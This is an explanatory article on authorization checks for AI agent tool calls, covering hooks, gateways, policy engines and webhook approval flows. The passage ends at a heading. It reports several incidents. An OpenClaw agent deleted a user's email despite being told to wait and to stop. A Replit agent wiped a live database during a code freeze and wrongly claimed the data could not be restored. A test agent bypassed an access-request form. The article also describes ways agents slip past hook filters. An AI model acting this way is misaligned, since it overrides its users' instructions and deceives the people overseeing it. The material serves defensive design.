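# Authorization backends for AI agents: webhooks, policy engines and human approval in chat

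## What it means to authorize an agent's action

An authorization backend is the system or person that decides whether an AI agent may take a given action. It can be a web service, a program that evaluates written rules, a second language model, or a person who presses a button in a chat tool. An agent needs one because it sends emails, edits records or moves money itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text that a human may or may not act on.

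The language model inside an agent produces only text, so the program around it, called the harness, carries out its actions. A developer describes a set of tools to the model, each a function with a name, a purpose and some arguments. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness reads this request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another tool call or a final reply. The function often runs on someone else's server, and many agents reach such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for discovering and calling tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how the application sends a tools/list request to list a server's tools, then a tools/call request for each action.

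Authorization takes place after the model proposes an action and before the harness runs it. Suppose an online shop's customer-support agent has the tool issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination). A customer complains about order 1182, and the model proposes a refund of $400 to the original card. No money has moved yet, because the proposal is just a few lines of data in the harness. The harness can run it, drop it, or hold it until a decision arrives from somewhere else.

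### A valid credential leaves the question open

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether this call may run. The two are easy to confuse because a single credential, such as an API key or an access token, often seems to do both. For example, a payment service checks that the token is valid and then pays out.

Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) gives an example similar to the shop's. A support agent holds a token with the scope billing:write, which lets it change billing data, because the billing system offers nothing narrower. A user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, and the refund goes through. The token was genuine and the agent was who it claimed to be. Auth0 sells authorization software and the case is hypothetical, but the mechanism is easy to verify because the scope specifies a resource type and an action,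 but not an amount.

An agent can exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. Vivek Vuppala, a product leader writing in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, recalls testing an office assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the agent tried to change the permission directly instead of filing a request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted component to use its privileges for the wrong party. The same can happen through prompt injection, where text the agent reads, such as a hidden instruction in a document, makes it act against its user's wishes.

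Authorization also depends on whose permissions are checked. Most agents run under their own service account, as the blogger maledias points out in *Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. An employee with no right to approve expenses can therefore ask the agent to deal with last week's pending ones, and the agent will succeed because the tool receives only the agent's credentials. maledias separates two questions. The first is whether the user may use the tool at all, which the harness should settle before the session starts by leaving forbidden tools out of the set it describes to the model. The second is whether a particular call may run with its arguments, which only a check on each call can settle. At the shop, every support session needs issue_refund, so the decision depends almost entirely on the arguments.

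A well-formed call can still fail for several separate reasons, which the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build* present as a series of boundaries. For the refund, the amount must be a number, order 1182 must exist, the shop's policy must permit the payment, and, if the policy requires human approval, someone must have approved this exact refund. Ordinary input validation covers the first two conditions, and authorization covers the other two.

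### Why the check sits outside the model

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to tell it what not to do. Summer Yue, who was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, tried this on her own email in February 2026. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she describes asking OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting messages anyway. At 6:00 PM she asked from her phone what was going on. She typed "Do not do that" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the computer. It stopped only when she killed all the processes on the host, according to a message she later sent it, which IBTimes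 UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes.

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the software compresses the earlier part. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* identifies this process, known as compaction, as the cause. The same approach had worked well on Yue's small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the compressed text left out the instruction. This is her own diagnosis, and nobody seems to have checked it independently. It would explain the first deletions, but hardly the ignored stop messages, which came later.

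UT Austin teaches a second case, from July 2025, in which forgetting may have played no part. On the ninth day of a software project on the coding platform Replit, an agent that had been told repeatedly to freeze the code ran a destructive change against the live database. It wiped records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. According to the slides, the freeze was only a verbal instruction, and the agent still had working credentials.

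An instruction is text in the model's input, alongside the customer's message and the contents of every document the agent has opened. It changes what the model is likely to propose but doesn't control what the harness runs. Yan draws this lesson from the inbox case, writing that a natural-language instruction "is not necessarily an enforced authorization boundary". maledias wants the boundary in deterministic code for the same reason. Vuppala cites tenets for agent identity design, proposed by the US standards institute NIST, that also separate the component that decides what to attempt from the one that decides what is permissible.

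If a check outside the model had held every deletion until Yue approved it, compaction could not have removed the check. The check would have needed careful design, though. The screenshot shows OpenClaw using a general tool for running commands, with the deletions written inside the command text, so a rule that looked for a tool named "delete email" would not have caught them.

### Enforcement point and decision backend

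An authorization check outside the model has two parts, stopping the tool call and deciding whether to allow it, and the same software need not do both. The enforcement point holds a call until a decision arrives, then runs or blocks it. It may be a hook in the harness, which runs the operator's own code before each call, or a gateway, which is a separate server between the agent and its tools. The decision backend is whatever the enforcement point consults for a decision.

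This division is much older than language models. The International Telecommunication Union approved an access control framework, *Information technology* (1995), that is identical to the ISO standard 10181-3. The Open Group's *Authorization (AZN) API* (2000) explains that in this framework an initiator asks to do something to a target, an enforcement function intercepts the request, and a decision function grants or denies it. The names that engineers use today, policy enforcement point (PEP) and policy decision point (PDP), appear in *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000), which is about routers and reserved bandwidth. There the enforcement point receives a message that needs a decision, sends a request to the decision point, and accepts or refuses according to the reply.

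Two details of that router design carry over to agents. First, the enforcement point must contact the decision point even when a message has no policy information, so a message can't bypass the check by omitting a field. Second, the decision point can run on the same machine as the enforcement point or on a remote one. This choice mattered to Yavatkar and colleagues because consulting a remote server at every hop would slow requests.

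A backend is pluggable if the operator can replace it without changing the agent's model, instructions or tools. If the shop wrote its refund limits into the code of issue_refund, it would have to release a new version of the tool each time a limit changed. With a separate backend, the enforcement point sends a description of the call and waits for an answer. The shop can start with a small web service and later move to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules against a structured description of a request.

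In practice this depends on a shared request format. *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)*, by the software vendor Curity, notes that an enforcement point built for Open Policy Agent, a policy engine, will not work with a decision point built for XACML, an older policy standard, because the two use different request formats. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), which the OpenID Foundation published as final in January 2026, defines a common format. A request has a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. For the refund, these would be the support agent, issue_refund with its amount and destination, order 1182, and perhaps the time of day. The specification leaves the policy language to the backend and does not fix the names of extra properties. A backend whose rules read "amount" will not recognize "refund_amount", so changing backends can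 still take an afternoon of mapping fields.

### Allow, deny, escalate

The shop's policy is short. Refunds up to $100 to the original card go through. Refunds above $100 and up to $1,000, again to the original card, need a support lead. The shop refuses anything above $1,000, and anything to another destination whatever the amount. For order 1182 this gives:

| Amount | Destination | Answer |
|---|---|---|
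| $60 | original card | allow |
| $100 | original card | allow |
| $400 | original card | escalate |
| $1,000 | original card | escalate |
| $1,200 | original card | deny |
| $60 | a different card | deny |

The last row shows that the destination rule has to override the amount rule. Applying the destination rule also requires knowing which card paid for the order, and the model should not supply that fact.

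Escalation postpones the decision by sending the call to a person, who must then allow or deny it. For the $400 refund, the enforcement point holds the call, the backend returns "escalate", and a support lead sees the order, the amount and the destination. If she approves, the harness runs the call. If she refuses, the harness passes the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the agent can explain it to the customer.

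The general standards have no such third answer. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026), a draft successor to XACML, defines a decision as Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable, none of which means "ask someone". The format from Gazitt and colleagues allows only true or false, but either answer may carry a context object with further information. One of the specification's examples is a refusal whose context states what stronger login would be needed. A backend can request escalation the same way, by returning "false" with a note that a support lead must approve. "False" is safer than "true" here because an enforcement point that ignores the note will block the $400 refund, which annoys a customer. If the backend sent "true" with the same note, an enforcement point that ignored it could pay the refund without approval, because the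 specification permits rejection in that situation but does not require it.

Systems built for agents tend to have all three answers from the start. Yan built an MCP proxy with rules for allow, ask and deny. The most restrictive matching rule applies, and a call with no matching rule goes to the user. An operator must also choose what happens when no decision arrives because the backend is down or the support lead has gone home. The system can fail closed, which blocks the call, or fail open, which lets it through. UT Austin tells its students never to treat an unavailable operator as implied permission, which seems plainly right for refunds.

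### How to compare backends

All the backends can return the same answer for order 1182, but they differ in other ways, including delay, the time between the proposed call and the answer. A customer in a live chat won't notice the fraction of a second it takes to evaluate a rule, but will notice the wait if the support lead who must approve the call is at lunch.

The quality of the decision record also matters. This is the stored entry showing what the agent asked to do, the answer, which rule or person gave it, and when. Agents that use a shared administrator account leave a poor record. As Vuppala describes it, the log shows a service account, and nobody can later establish who wanted the change or who approved it. The agent's own report of what happened is not an adequate substitute. In the Replit case, that report was the only record, and it wrongly claimed that the data could not be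 restored.

The remaining measure is the operator's work, which includes writing and maintaining rules and answering requests. Counting only the requests can be misleading. Yan ran an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants who set standing rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for those who approved every action, but their total time was not reliably lower when it included setting the rules. Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading.

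### What authorization cannot do

An authorization check applies only when a tool call starts. If the call launches a script, the script can open files and contact other servers without making more tool calls, so the enforcement point can't intercept those actions. A sandbox contains running code by using the operating system to restrict what a program can access and consume. UT Austin treats authorization and sandboxing as separate layers of control. In its example, a grading program calls the university's course system directly. Permission rules on tool calls don't apply to that request, and the operating system "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one."

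If the shop's support agent also had a tool for running code, and that code could reach the payment credential, the agent could likewise send a $5,000 refund without issue_refund ever appearing in the log. A sandbox might block the connection to the payment service, but if it allowed the connection, it could not distinguish a $40 refund from a $400 one. Auth0 therefore recommends keeping credentials away from the model and having the billing service enforce its own limits, though it concedes that many systems still pass API keys into the code that wraps their tools.

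Authorization also doesn't prevent harm that the rules permit. A customer who lies about a broken kettle gets his $90 even though the policy worked as written. A related problem is that people approve actions they should refuse. In Yan's experiment, participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group with standing rules, 148 of a calculated 245 unwanted actions ran. An "allow" rule let 15 of them run automatically, and people approved the other 133 when prompted. Enforcement worked as designed in all 148 cases, though people may guard their own accounts more closely than they did in the simulation.

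Model training changes which calls the model proposes. A better-trained agent would give the enforcement point less to stop, but training cannot guarantee that the agent never proposes a bad call. Authorization acts later, on the proposed call, and leaves the model unchanged. Vuppala's test agent went around the request form after only a mention of a deadline and an absent owner, and a refusal at the permission endpoint would have stopped that call without retraining the model. After the deletions, OpenClaw apologized to Yue and assured her that it would not happen again, but that assurance, like her original instruction, was only text and could not block the next command.

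## Where a tool call is stopped and what the backend is told

The shop can stop the $400 refund either with a hook in the harness or at a gateway. The choice affects what the operator can tell the backend about the refund, which actions never reach the backend, and who can turn off the check.

### Hooks inside the harness

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a hook named PreToolUse that runs after the model writes the arguments of a tool call and before the harness acts on them. The operator can attach a shell command, a web address, a tool on an MCP server, a prompt for a Claude model, or a small agent that can read files before it answers. Whatever the operator attaches receives a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments, an identifier for the call, and some session details, such as the current folder.

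A hook can return "allow", "deny", "ask" or "defer". "Ask" prompts the user to approve or reject the call, and "defer" pauses an unattended run so that another program can collect an answer and resume it. When hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence, followed by "defer", "ask" and "allow". If a hook returns nothing, Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules to decide whether the call runs.

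A hook can't stop a tool call if its filter doesn't match the tool's name. Suppose the refund tool sits on an MCP server named "shop", so its full name in Claude Code is `mcp__shop__issue_refund`. To cover every tool on that server, the filter has to be `mcp__shop__.*`. If an operator sets it to `mcp__shop`, Claude Code compares that with the full name, finds no match and never runs the hook.

PreToolUse also runs only when the model calls a tool. If a user types @ and a file name in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so a hook on file reads doesn't run. Shell commands leave a larger gap, because the hook receives only the command's text, such as `python close_tickets.py`. Anthropic's example hook blocks commands that contain `rm -rf`, but it wouldn't block a Python script that deleted the same files. Anthropic describes its filter for shell commands as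 best-effort and advises operators to enforce hard limits through the permission system.

Anyone who can edit the settings file can delete the hook or switch off all hooks with one line. An administrator can prevent this by defining the hook in managed settings, where users and projects can't disable it. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a hook's "deny" holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts, but its "allow" can't override a deny rule in the settings.

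An operator can also disable the hook by accident. If the path to the script contains a typo, the script never starts, and by default Claude Code runs the tool call anyway. It also runs the call if the script exits with code 1, the usual Unix exit code for failure, because only code 2 blocks the call. Setting `onFailure` to "block" stops the call in both cases and when the hook times out.

A shop that wrote its own support agent might use a library such as Vercel's AI SDK, whose toolApproval callback runs before each tool call. Vercel's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a package that uses this callback to consult Open Policy Agent. The policy engine receives the tool's name and arguments, an object that the application fills in, and the full history of messages and tool calls. A rule can use that history to count earlier refunds. A PreToolUse hook doesn't receive the full history in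 its arguments.

The possible answers are allow, deny, requires-approval and not-applicable, which is for calls that match no rule. The SDK treats not-applicable as allow. If the shop wrote rules for issue_refund and later added a tool for issuing gift cards, the agent could issue gift cards unchecked until someone wrote a rule for them. A default deny in the policy prevents this.

Whoever deploys the application controls `toolApproval`, and Vercel provides two ways to turn enforcement off. The first, shadow mode, evaluates and reports every decision but approves all calls until the developer sets `enforce` to true. Vercel recommends it for new policies because a first version almost always denies something by mistake. The second, a helper function for local development, allows every call when no policy file exists. Vercel's example reads the file's location from an environment variable,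 so an operator who used the same code in production and forgot to set the variable would have no authorization and get no error message.

Vercel also acknowledges that an agent can get around a rule by using a more general tool. A policy may forbid `git push` through the git tool, but a shell tool can run the same command. Vercel recommends parsing the shell command and applying the git rule to the result. Its sample code splits the command at the spaces and takes the first word as the program. In `cd repo && git push`, that word is `cd`, so the git rule wouldn't match, and the push would run unless the policy denied by default. Vercel does advise developers to deny any command they can't reduce to a clean invocation. It recommends a sandbox to control what an approved program goes on to do.

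OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, has a similar hook called `before_tool_call`. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, the hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can rewrite the arguments, block the call with a reason, or pause the run for approval. One example requests approval before every use of `exec`, OpenClaw's general tool for running commands. If Yue's version supported such a hook and her commands went through `exec`, it could have paused the deletions even though they were inside command text, but it would also have interrupted her for every harmless command.

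An OpenClaw hook can block a tool call but can't allow one that another policy forbids. OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* recommends combining the hook with optional tools, which are hidden from the model until the operator enables them. The hook is a plugin file named in the agent's configuration, so the person who runs the agent can remove it. This would hardly matter for Yue, since the hook would protect her own inbox. A company that wants to restrict its employees' agents needs a check that the employees can't edit.

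### Gateways in front of the tools

With a gateway, the operator gives the agent the gateway's address instead of the tool server's. The agent sends its tools/call request there, and the gateway forwards it to the tool server only if the backend allows the call. Microsoft built its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit to sit between the agent and the tool server because MCP has no built-in point for checking policy before a call runs. The toolkit was in public preview in April 2026, so some features may change.

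The toolkit checks each call against written rules, then allows it, denies it or requires approval. It also scans tool descriptions before the model reads them, since a malicious server can hide instructions there, and inspects the server's response before the agent receives it. A hook that runs only before tool calls would check neither the descriptions nor the responses.

Microsoft supports its case with an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. With only safety instructions in place, the policy violation rate was 26.67%. This is the vendor's own figure, and it measures how poorly instructions work as a boundary, not how well the toolkit stops determined attacks.

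A gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. If the support agent's harness has a built-in shell tool, commands run through that tool execute on the agent's machine and never reach the gateway. The gateway may also have less information than a hook, because an MCP tool call carries the tool's name and arguments but not the conversation. Microsoft's toolkit evaluates each call separately, so four refunds of $100 on order 1182 would each satisfy the shop's rule for small refunds, even though they total the $400 that needs a support lead. Microsoft has put rules for sequences of calls on its roadmap.

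The main advantage of a gateway is that a user can't disable it by editing a settings file on a laptop, because it runs elsewhere. He could still bypass it if the payment server accepted direct connections. The shop can prevent that by keeping the payment credential on the gateway and making the server refuse other callers. Then, if the gateway is missing, all refunds stop instead of going through unchecked. Microsoft also offers its toolkit as a library for several programming languages, but a copy that runs inside the agent's process loses much of this protection.

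Amazon's managed gateway, Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, presents a company's existing services to agents as MCP tools and can check each call against rules the company attaches. Like any gateway, it has no effect on actions that bypass it. Whoever administers the company's Amazon account decides who can change or detach the rules, and can exclude the agent's developers.

### Writing the request

The enforcement point can describe the refund in the AuthZEN format from the previous section. The final specification passed by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, and is not subject to further revision, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026).

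About a dozen engines seem to support the AuthZEN format in some way, though the exact number is hard to establish. OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Work Group Announces Authorization Interop Results* names nine companies that passed its tests. Aserto's *OpenID AuthZEN, One Year In* counts 12 implementations at one event, but three were Aserto's own, and vendors could take part with a proxy that translated requests into their native format. A developer's post, *Why I Built opa-authzen-interop* (2026), lists Open Policy Agent alongside Cerbos, Topaz, OpenFGA, Axiomatics, WSO2 and others. By April 2026, the developer's plugin for Open Policy Agent had passed all 40 tests for single requests but had not implemented batch requests. Many of these tests used drafts of the specification, so an operator should still test the chosen engine against the final version.

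Gazitt and colleagues require a type and an identifier for the subject and the resource, and a name for the action. Everything else is optional. The shop's enforcement point could send this:

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent",
    "id": "support-agent"
  },
  "action": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "properties": {
      "amount": 400,
      "destination": "card-5519"
    }
  },
  "resource": {
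    "type": "order",
    "id": "1182",
    "properties": {
      "customer": "cust-2071",
      "total": 400,
      "paid_with": "card-5519"
    }
  },
  "context": {
    "signed_in_customer": "cust-2071",
    "time": "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z",
    "stated_reason": "Coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank"
  }
}
```

Someone has to write the code that turns a tool call into this request. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a standard mapping for MCP tools, called COAZ, so that a gateway can build the request itself. In the example from the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, the subject is a human user, Alice, and the agent's identifier goes in the context. That suits an agent acting for an employee, because the employee's permissions should limit what the agent can do. The shop's customer has no authority to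 issue refunds, so here the agent is the subject and the customer goes in the context.

COAZ is still a draft, which the working group adopted in June 2026. Its members have argued over what the request should name. *Updated COAZ proposal*, a mailing-list message, describes two options. The request can name the tool the subject would call, or the operation it would perform on the underlying object. For the shop, the question would be either "may this agent call issue_refund?" or "may this agent refund order 1182?" A gateway can generate the first question for any tool without information about what the tool does, while the second fits rules that the shop may already have for its human staff.

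At the same time, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a second draft, the Access Request and Approval Profile, which covers actions that policy can't authorize until a further condition, such as approval, is met. The profile could eventually give escalation a standard format, but for now the shop must improvise one inside a "false" answer.

### Facts and claims in the same request

The JSON mixes facts from the shop's own systems with text that the model wrote, and nothing in the format distinguishes them:

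| Field | Source | Model-written? |
|---|---|---|
| subject id | the agent's verified credential | no |
| amount and destination | arguments of the tool call | yes |
| order id | argument of the tool call | yes |
| order's customer, total and card | the shop's order record | no |
| signed-in customer | the website's login session | no |
| time | the enforcement point's clock | no |
| stated reason | the model's explanation | yes |

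A rule can safely use the model's amount and destination because they describe what the tool will do. If the model writes 400, the tool will pay $400, so the backend can compare that number with the limit. The stated reason, however, is a claim about the world, and it may be wrong even if the model repeats the customer's words accurately.

Suppose a developer wants to reduce routine escalations and adds a rule that allows refunds up to $1,000 when the stated reason mentions a lead's approval. A customer requesting a $400 refund types, "Your support lead already approved this by phone." The model accepts the claim and writes "refund approved by support lead" as its reason. The backend finds the phrase and allows the refund. The backend should instead get the approval from the system that records the lead's decision, through a field that the model can't write.

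A less obvious mistake is to let the model supply both sides of a comparison. If the developer skips the order lookup for the destination rule and has the model fill in `paid_with` from the conversation, a thief can claim to have paid with card-7702 and ask for a $60 refund to that card. The two fields match, so the backend logs the rule as passed and allows a refund that the shop's policy should deny.

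The rule must also check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. If the model requests a refund on order 1128 instead of 1182, the lookup will return accurate facts about someone else's purchase. These checks depend on the enforcement point filling in the request correctly. Gazitt and colleagues acknowledge that the backend must trust the enforcement point, which has to enforce the answer anyway.

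Two of the harnesses help separate facts from claims. OpenClaw passes the model's arguments in one object and identifies the person who started the run in another, which it fills in itself. It warns that a missing field is "unproven", so a policy that needs the field should deny the call. Anthropic gives the hook both an MCP server's name and the source of its definition, and advises operators to base trust on the source, because anyone could name a server "payments" and benefit from a rule meant for the real one.

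COAZ marks the difference inside the mapping, where `$token` indicates a value from the access token and `$params` an argument of the call. But the tool's author declares the mapping, which arrives with the tool's description, according to slides from the MCP Dev Summit (2026). In the slides' example, the author also sets the action to "read". A dishonest author could presumably do the same for a tool that changes records, so a gateway should accept mappings only from servers that its operator trusts.

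The harness must run a tool call with exactly the arguments that the backend checked. Hooks can rewrite arguments, for example to remove a password, and a rewrite after the check could change an approved amount from $40 to $400. OpenClaw freezes the arguments once a hook requests approval, so later hooks can block the call but can't change it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a server reviews calls in place of the user. Claude Code can deny a call that a hook changed, because the server reviewed the original version.

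### After a denial

The backend sends a denial to the enforcement point, which then passes it to the model. HTTP status codes cause problems at both steps. Many web developers would refuse a refund with 403, "Forbidden", but AuthZEN uses 403 to report an error with the request itself. It returns a denial as a successful response, with status 200 and `"decision": false` in the body.

Confusing them can let the refund through. When a Claude Code hook sends the call to a web address, Claude Code treats any status outside the 200 range as a failed hook, which by default doesn't block the call. If the backend refused the $400 refund with a bare 403, Claude Code could still continue. The backend has to return status 200 with Claude Code's own "deny" field, and the operator should also set `onFailure` to "block". Connecting the hook directly to an AuthZEN engine probably wouldn't work either, because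 Claude Code expects a different JSON format from `"decision": false`. A small adapter can translate the answer.

The model then needs a message that explains what happened. "403 Forbidden" alone doesn't show whether a rule blocked the refund, the agent's credential expired or the payment service is malfunctioning. An agent that treats the error as a temporary fault may repeat the call or look for another tool that does the same job. Microsoft lists aggressive retries against a failing server among the risks of MCP, because they can overload other services and the protocol has nothing to stop them.

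A structured refusal gives the model a reason and, ideally, an alternative. If the agent asks to send the refund to card-7702, the backend could return this:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reason_admin": "Rule refund-destination: card-7702 is not card-5519",
    "reason_user": "Refunds can only go to the card that paid for the order"
  }
}
```

The enforcement point passes `reason_user` to the model as the result of the tool call. The agent can then offer the customer a refund to the original card and submit a new call, which the backend checks again. All three harnesses can give the model a reason for a denial. Vercel calls this a result that "the model can reason about" but gives no figures on how often agents recover this way.

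Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* reports that COAZ returns a denial as an error in JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses, so the tool can't run and the client can't ignore the refusal. Such an error can also carry an explanation, so giving a reason doesn't require a softer refusal. Cerbos has an interest in COAZ because it sells an authorization engine and has an author on the draft, but the design makes sense because the enforcement point stops the call whether or not the model interprets the reason correctly.

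The refusal should also show whether a rule denied the call or the policy check failed. When Vercel's policy engine is unreachable, its package denies the call and gives the model the error message as the reason. Blocking the refund is right, but the agent might tell a customer that the shop has rejected his claim when the policy server was only restarting. If a separate field held the value "policy" or "unavailable", the agent could explain the rule in the first case and suggest trying again later in the second.

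However, a detailed reason also helps an agent that has gone wrong. If a prompt injection has directed the agent to extract as much money as possible, the agent can learn from the message "refunds above $100 need a support lead" to ask for $100 at a time. Gazitt and colleagues warn that an attacker could also work out a backend's policies by sending many requests, and they recommend authenticating the enforcement point. Authentication stops strangers from querying the backend directly, but it doesn't stop a misdirected agent, whose calls arrive through the shop's own authenticated enforcement point.

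Vague refusals wouldn't protect the shop's $100 refund limit for long, because an agent refused $400 could try $200 and then $100, and the third call would succeed. The better defense is a rule that works even when the agent knows it, such as one that counts earlier refunds in the order record toward the limit. Telling the agent about the limit then carries little risk and helps an honest agent explain the delay.

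Some reasons should still stay out of the model's input. If the shop refuses a refund because its fraud system has flagged the customer's account, the agent may tell the customer this, and the customer then learns how to avoid detection next time. The example in Gazitt and colleagues' specification has separate reasons for administrators and users. The shop can record the fraud flag in `reason_admin` and have the agent say only that a colleague will review the request.

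## Webhooks and hosted decision services

With a webhook, the enforcement point sends each proposed refund to a web address the shop chooses. The shop can run the service at that address itself or pay another company to host it. Either way, every refund depends on a network request that may fail or arrive twice.

### The request and its signature

When the model proposes the $400 refund on order 1182, the enforcement point holds the call and builds the JSON request described in the previous section. It adds an identifier for the call, signs the request and sends it to the service as an HTTP POST. The connection stays open while the service checks the signature and applies the shop's rules. The harness runs issue_refund if the reply is "allow" and skips it if the reply is "deny".

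A signature lets the service detect forged or altered requests. The usual method, HMAC, needs a secret key that only the enforcement point and the service have. The enforcement point runs the key, the current time and the request body through a hash function and puts the result in a header. The service repeats the calculation. If someone changed an amount in the body from 400 to 40 on the way, the results differ and the service rejects the request. Because the calculation includes the time, the service can also reject an old request that someone recorded and sent again.

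Many products use a bearer token instead, a secret string that the sender puts in a header. The token shows that the sender knows the secret but doesn't protect the body, so the connection needs encryption. Claude Code's HTTP hooks can send such a token. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code reads the token from an environment variable only if the operator has listed that variable as allowed, and otherwise sends an empty string. The service would then correctly reject the request, and Claude Code would treat the rejection like any other failed hook.

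The service must also prove its identity, since an impostor could answer "allow" to everything. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, dealt with this before today's agents existed. Its admission webhooks let an outside service accept or reject a change before it is stored. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the service must have an HTTPS address so that Kubernetes can verify its certificate. Kubernetes leaves authenticating the caller to the operator, and the project's example server doesn't do it. Dreyer and Sattanathan of Arcade, which sells a runtime for agents' tools, describe a choice between a bearer token and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.

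### When the answer has to wait for a person

The $400 refund needs approval from a support lead, who can't answer in milliseconds. The service can keep the connection open until she does. Veto, a library that checks agents' tool calls, gives sample code for this. The service posts a message with buttons to Slack, keeps the pending call in memory and replies when someone presses a button. Veto's example configuration allows 30 seconds for the reply. If the lead presses "Approve" after 40 seconds, Veto has already denied the refund, but the sample code accepts her click without telling her. If the service restarts while she is reading, it loses the pending call and her click does nothing.

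The asynchronous form avoids the long connection. The service replies immediately that the decision is pending:

```json
{
  "decision": "pending",
  "approval_id": "apr-3391",
  "call_id": "call-7f20",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T14:35:00Z"
}
```

The enforcement point saves the call with its exact arguments, and the agent can tell the customer that a colleague has to confirm the refund. The enforcement point then gets the decision by polling or by callback. With polling, it checks the status of apr-3391 with the service every few seconds. Polling needs only outgoing requests and can resume after a restart, but the decision may arrive a few seconds late. With a callback, the service sends the decision to an address at the shop as soon as the lead answers. Callbacks can fail to arrive, so the enforcement point should still poll occasionally.

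A callback address needs its own authentication because a message sent there can release money. If the shop accepted any message containing "apr-3391" and "approved", a customer who learned the identifier could approve his own refund. Veto's sample code has a similar weakness because it doesn't check that button presses came from Slack, so a shop that copied the code would have to add that check.

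The facts may also change during the wait. Suppose another employee refunds order 1182 by phone at 14:20, and the lead approves the agent's request at 14:30. The customer could then receive $800, so the enforcement point should look up the order again and repeat the check before it pays. The expiry time keeps the lead from approving a forgotten request days later.

### Time limits and retries

Kubernetes waits up to 10 seconds for an admission webhook by default, and operators can set the timeout to between 1 and 30 seconds. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends a short timeout because webhooks should typically answer within milliseconds. People can't reliably answer within 30 seconds, so admission webhooks are a precedent only for synchronous authorization.

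Claude Code's HTTP hooks time out after 600 seconds by default. That might be long enough for an attentive support lead to respond, but if the service hangs, a customer in a live chat could wait ten minutes. The shop would do better to set a two-second timeout for the rule check and handle the lead's approval asynchronously.

The timeout an operator sets may not be the one that applies. Red Hat's bug report *Webhook OpenShift timeout set to 13s* describes a case in OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. Operators could configure a longer timeout, but the server stopped waiting after 13 seconds because that value was hard-coded. Red Hat has since marked the report as resolved. An agent's request may be subject to several timeouts, for example in the harness, a proxy and the service itself, and the shortest one takes effect. An operator can find it with a test service that deliberately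 answers late.

If a request fails, the enforcement point can send it again. Arcade lets the operator set the number of attempts and waits longer before each retry. It retries only after server errors, timeouts and connection failures, which may be temporary. Retries also count against the time limit. Three attempts of two seconds each, with waits of half a second and one second between them, can take 7.5 seconds. A five-second limit set elsewhere in the system would end the check before the third attempt began.

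### One approval, one refund

A timeout doesn't show whether the service received the request. Suppose the service messages the support lead to approve the refund, but its reply never reaches the enforcement point, which sends the request again. If the service doesn't recognize the repeated request, it messages her a second time. She approves both messages, and the shop pays the refund twice, for a total of $800.

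Kubernetes advises developers to make object-modifying webhooks idempotent, so that running one again has no further effect. In one of its examples, a webhook adds a helper container only if no container with that name exists. A version that puts the current time in the name adds another container each time it runs. The refund service can likewise create an approval request only if it has none for this call. To recognize a repeated call, it needs a stable identifier, which Claude Code provides as `tool_use_id` and Veto as `call_id`. Kubernetes also sends a random identifier with each request and requires the service to copy it into the reply, so that the reply can't be matched to the wrong request.

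The shop must also prevent the harness from using one approval twice. It can store the approval with a status and change "approved" to "used" in a single database operation that can succeed only once. If a callback and a poll both report the lead's decision, only one of them can start the payment. The stored approval should also include the arguments, so that it covers only $400 to card-5519.

If the harness crashes after marking the approval as used but before paying the refund, the customer gets nothing. If it pays first and marks the approval afterwards, a crash between the two steps could lead to a second payment. The usual solution is to send the identifier to the payment service too, as an idempotency key. The service records the key and doesn't pay twice for it, so the harness can safely repeat its request after a crash.

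None of this helps if the model proposes the refund again after a timeout, because the new call has a new identifier. Only a rule that counts earlier refunds on the order would catch the duplicate.

### Fail closed or fail open

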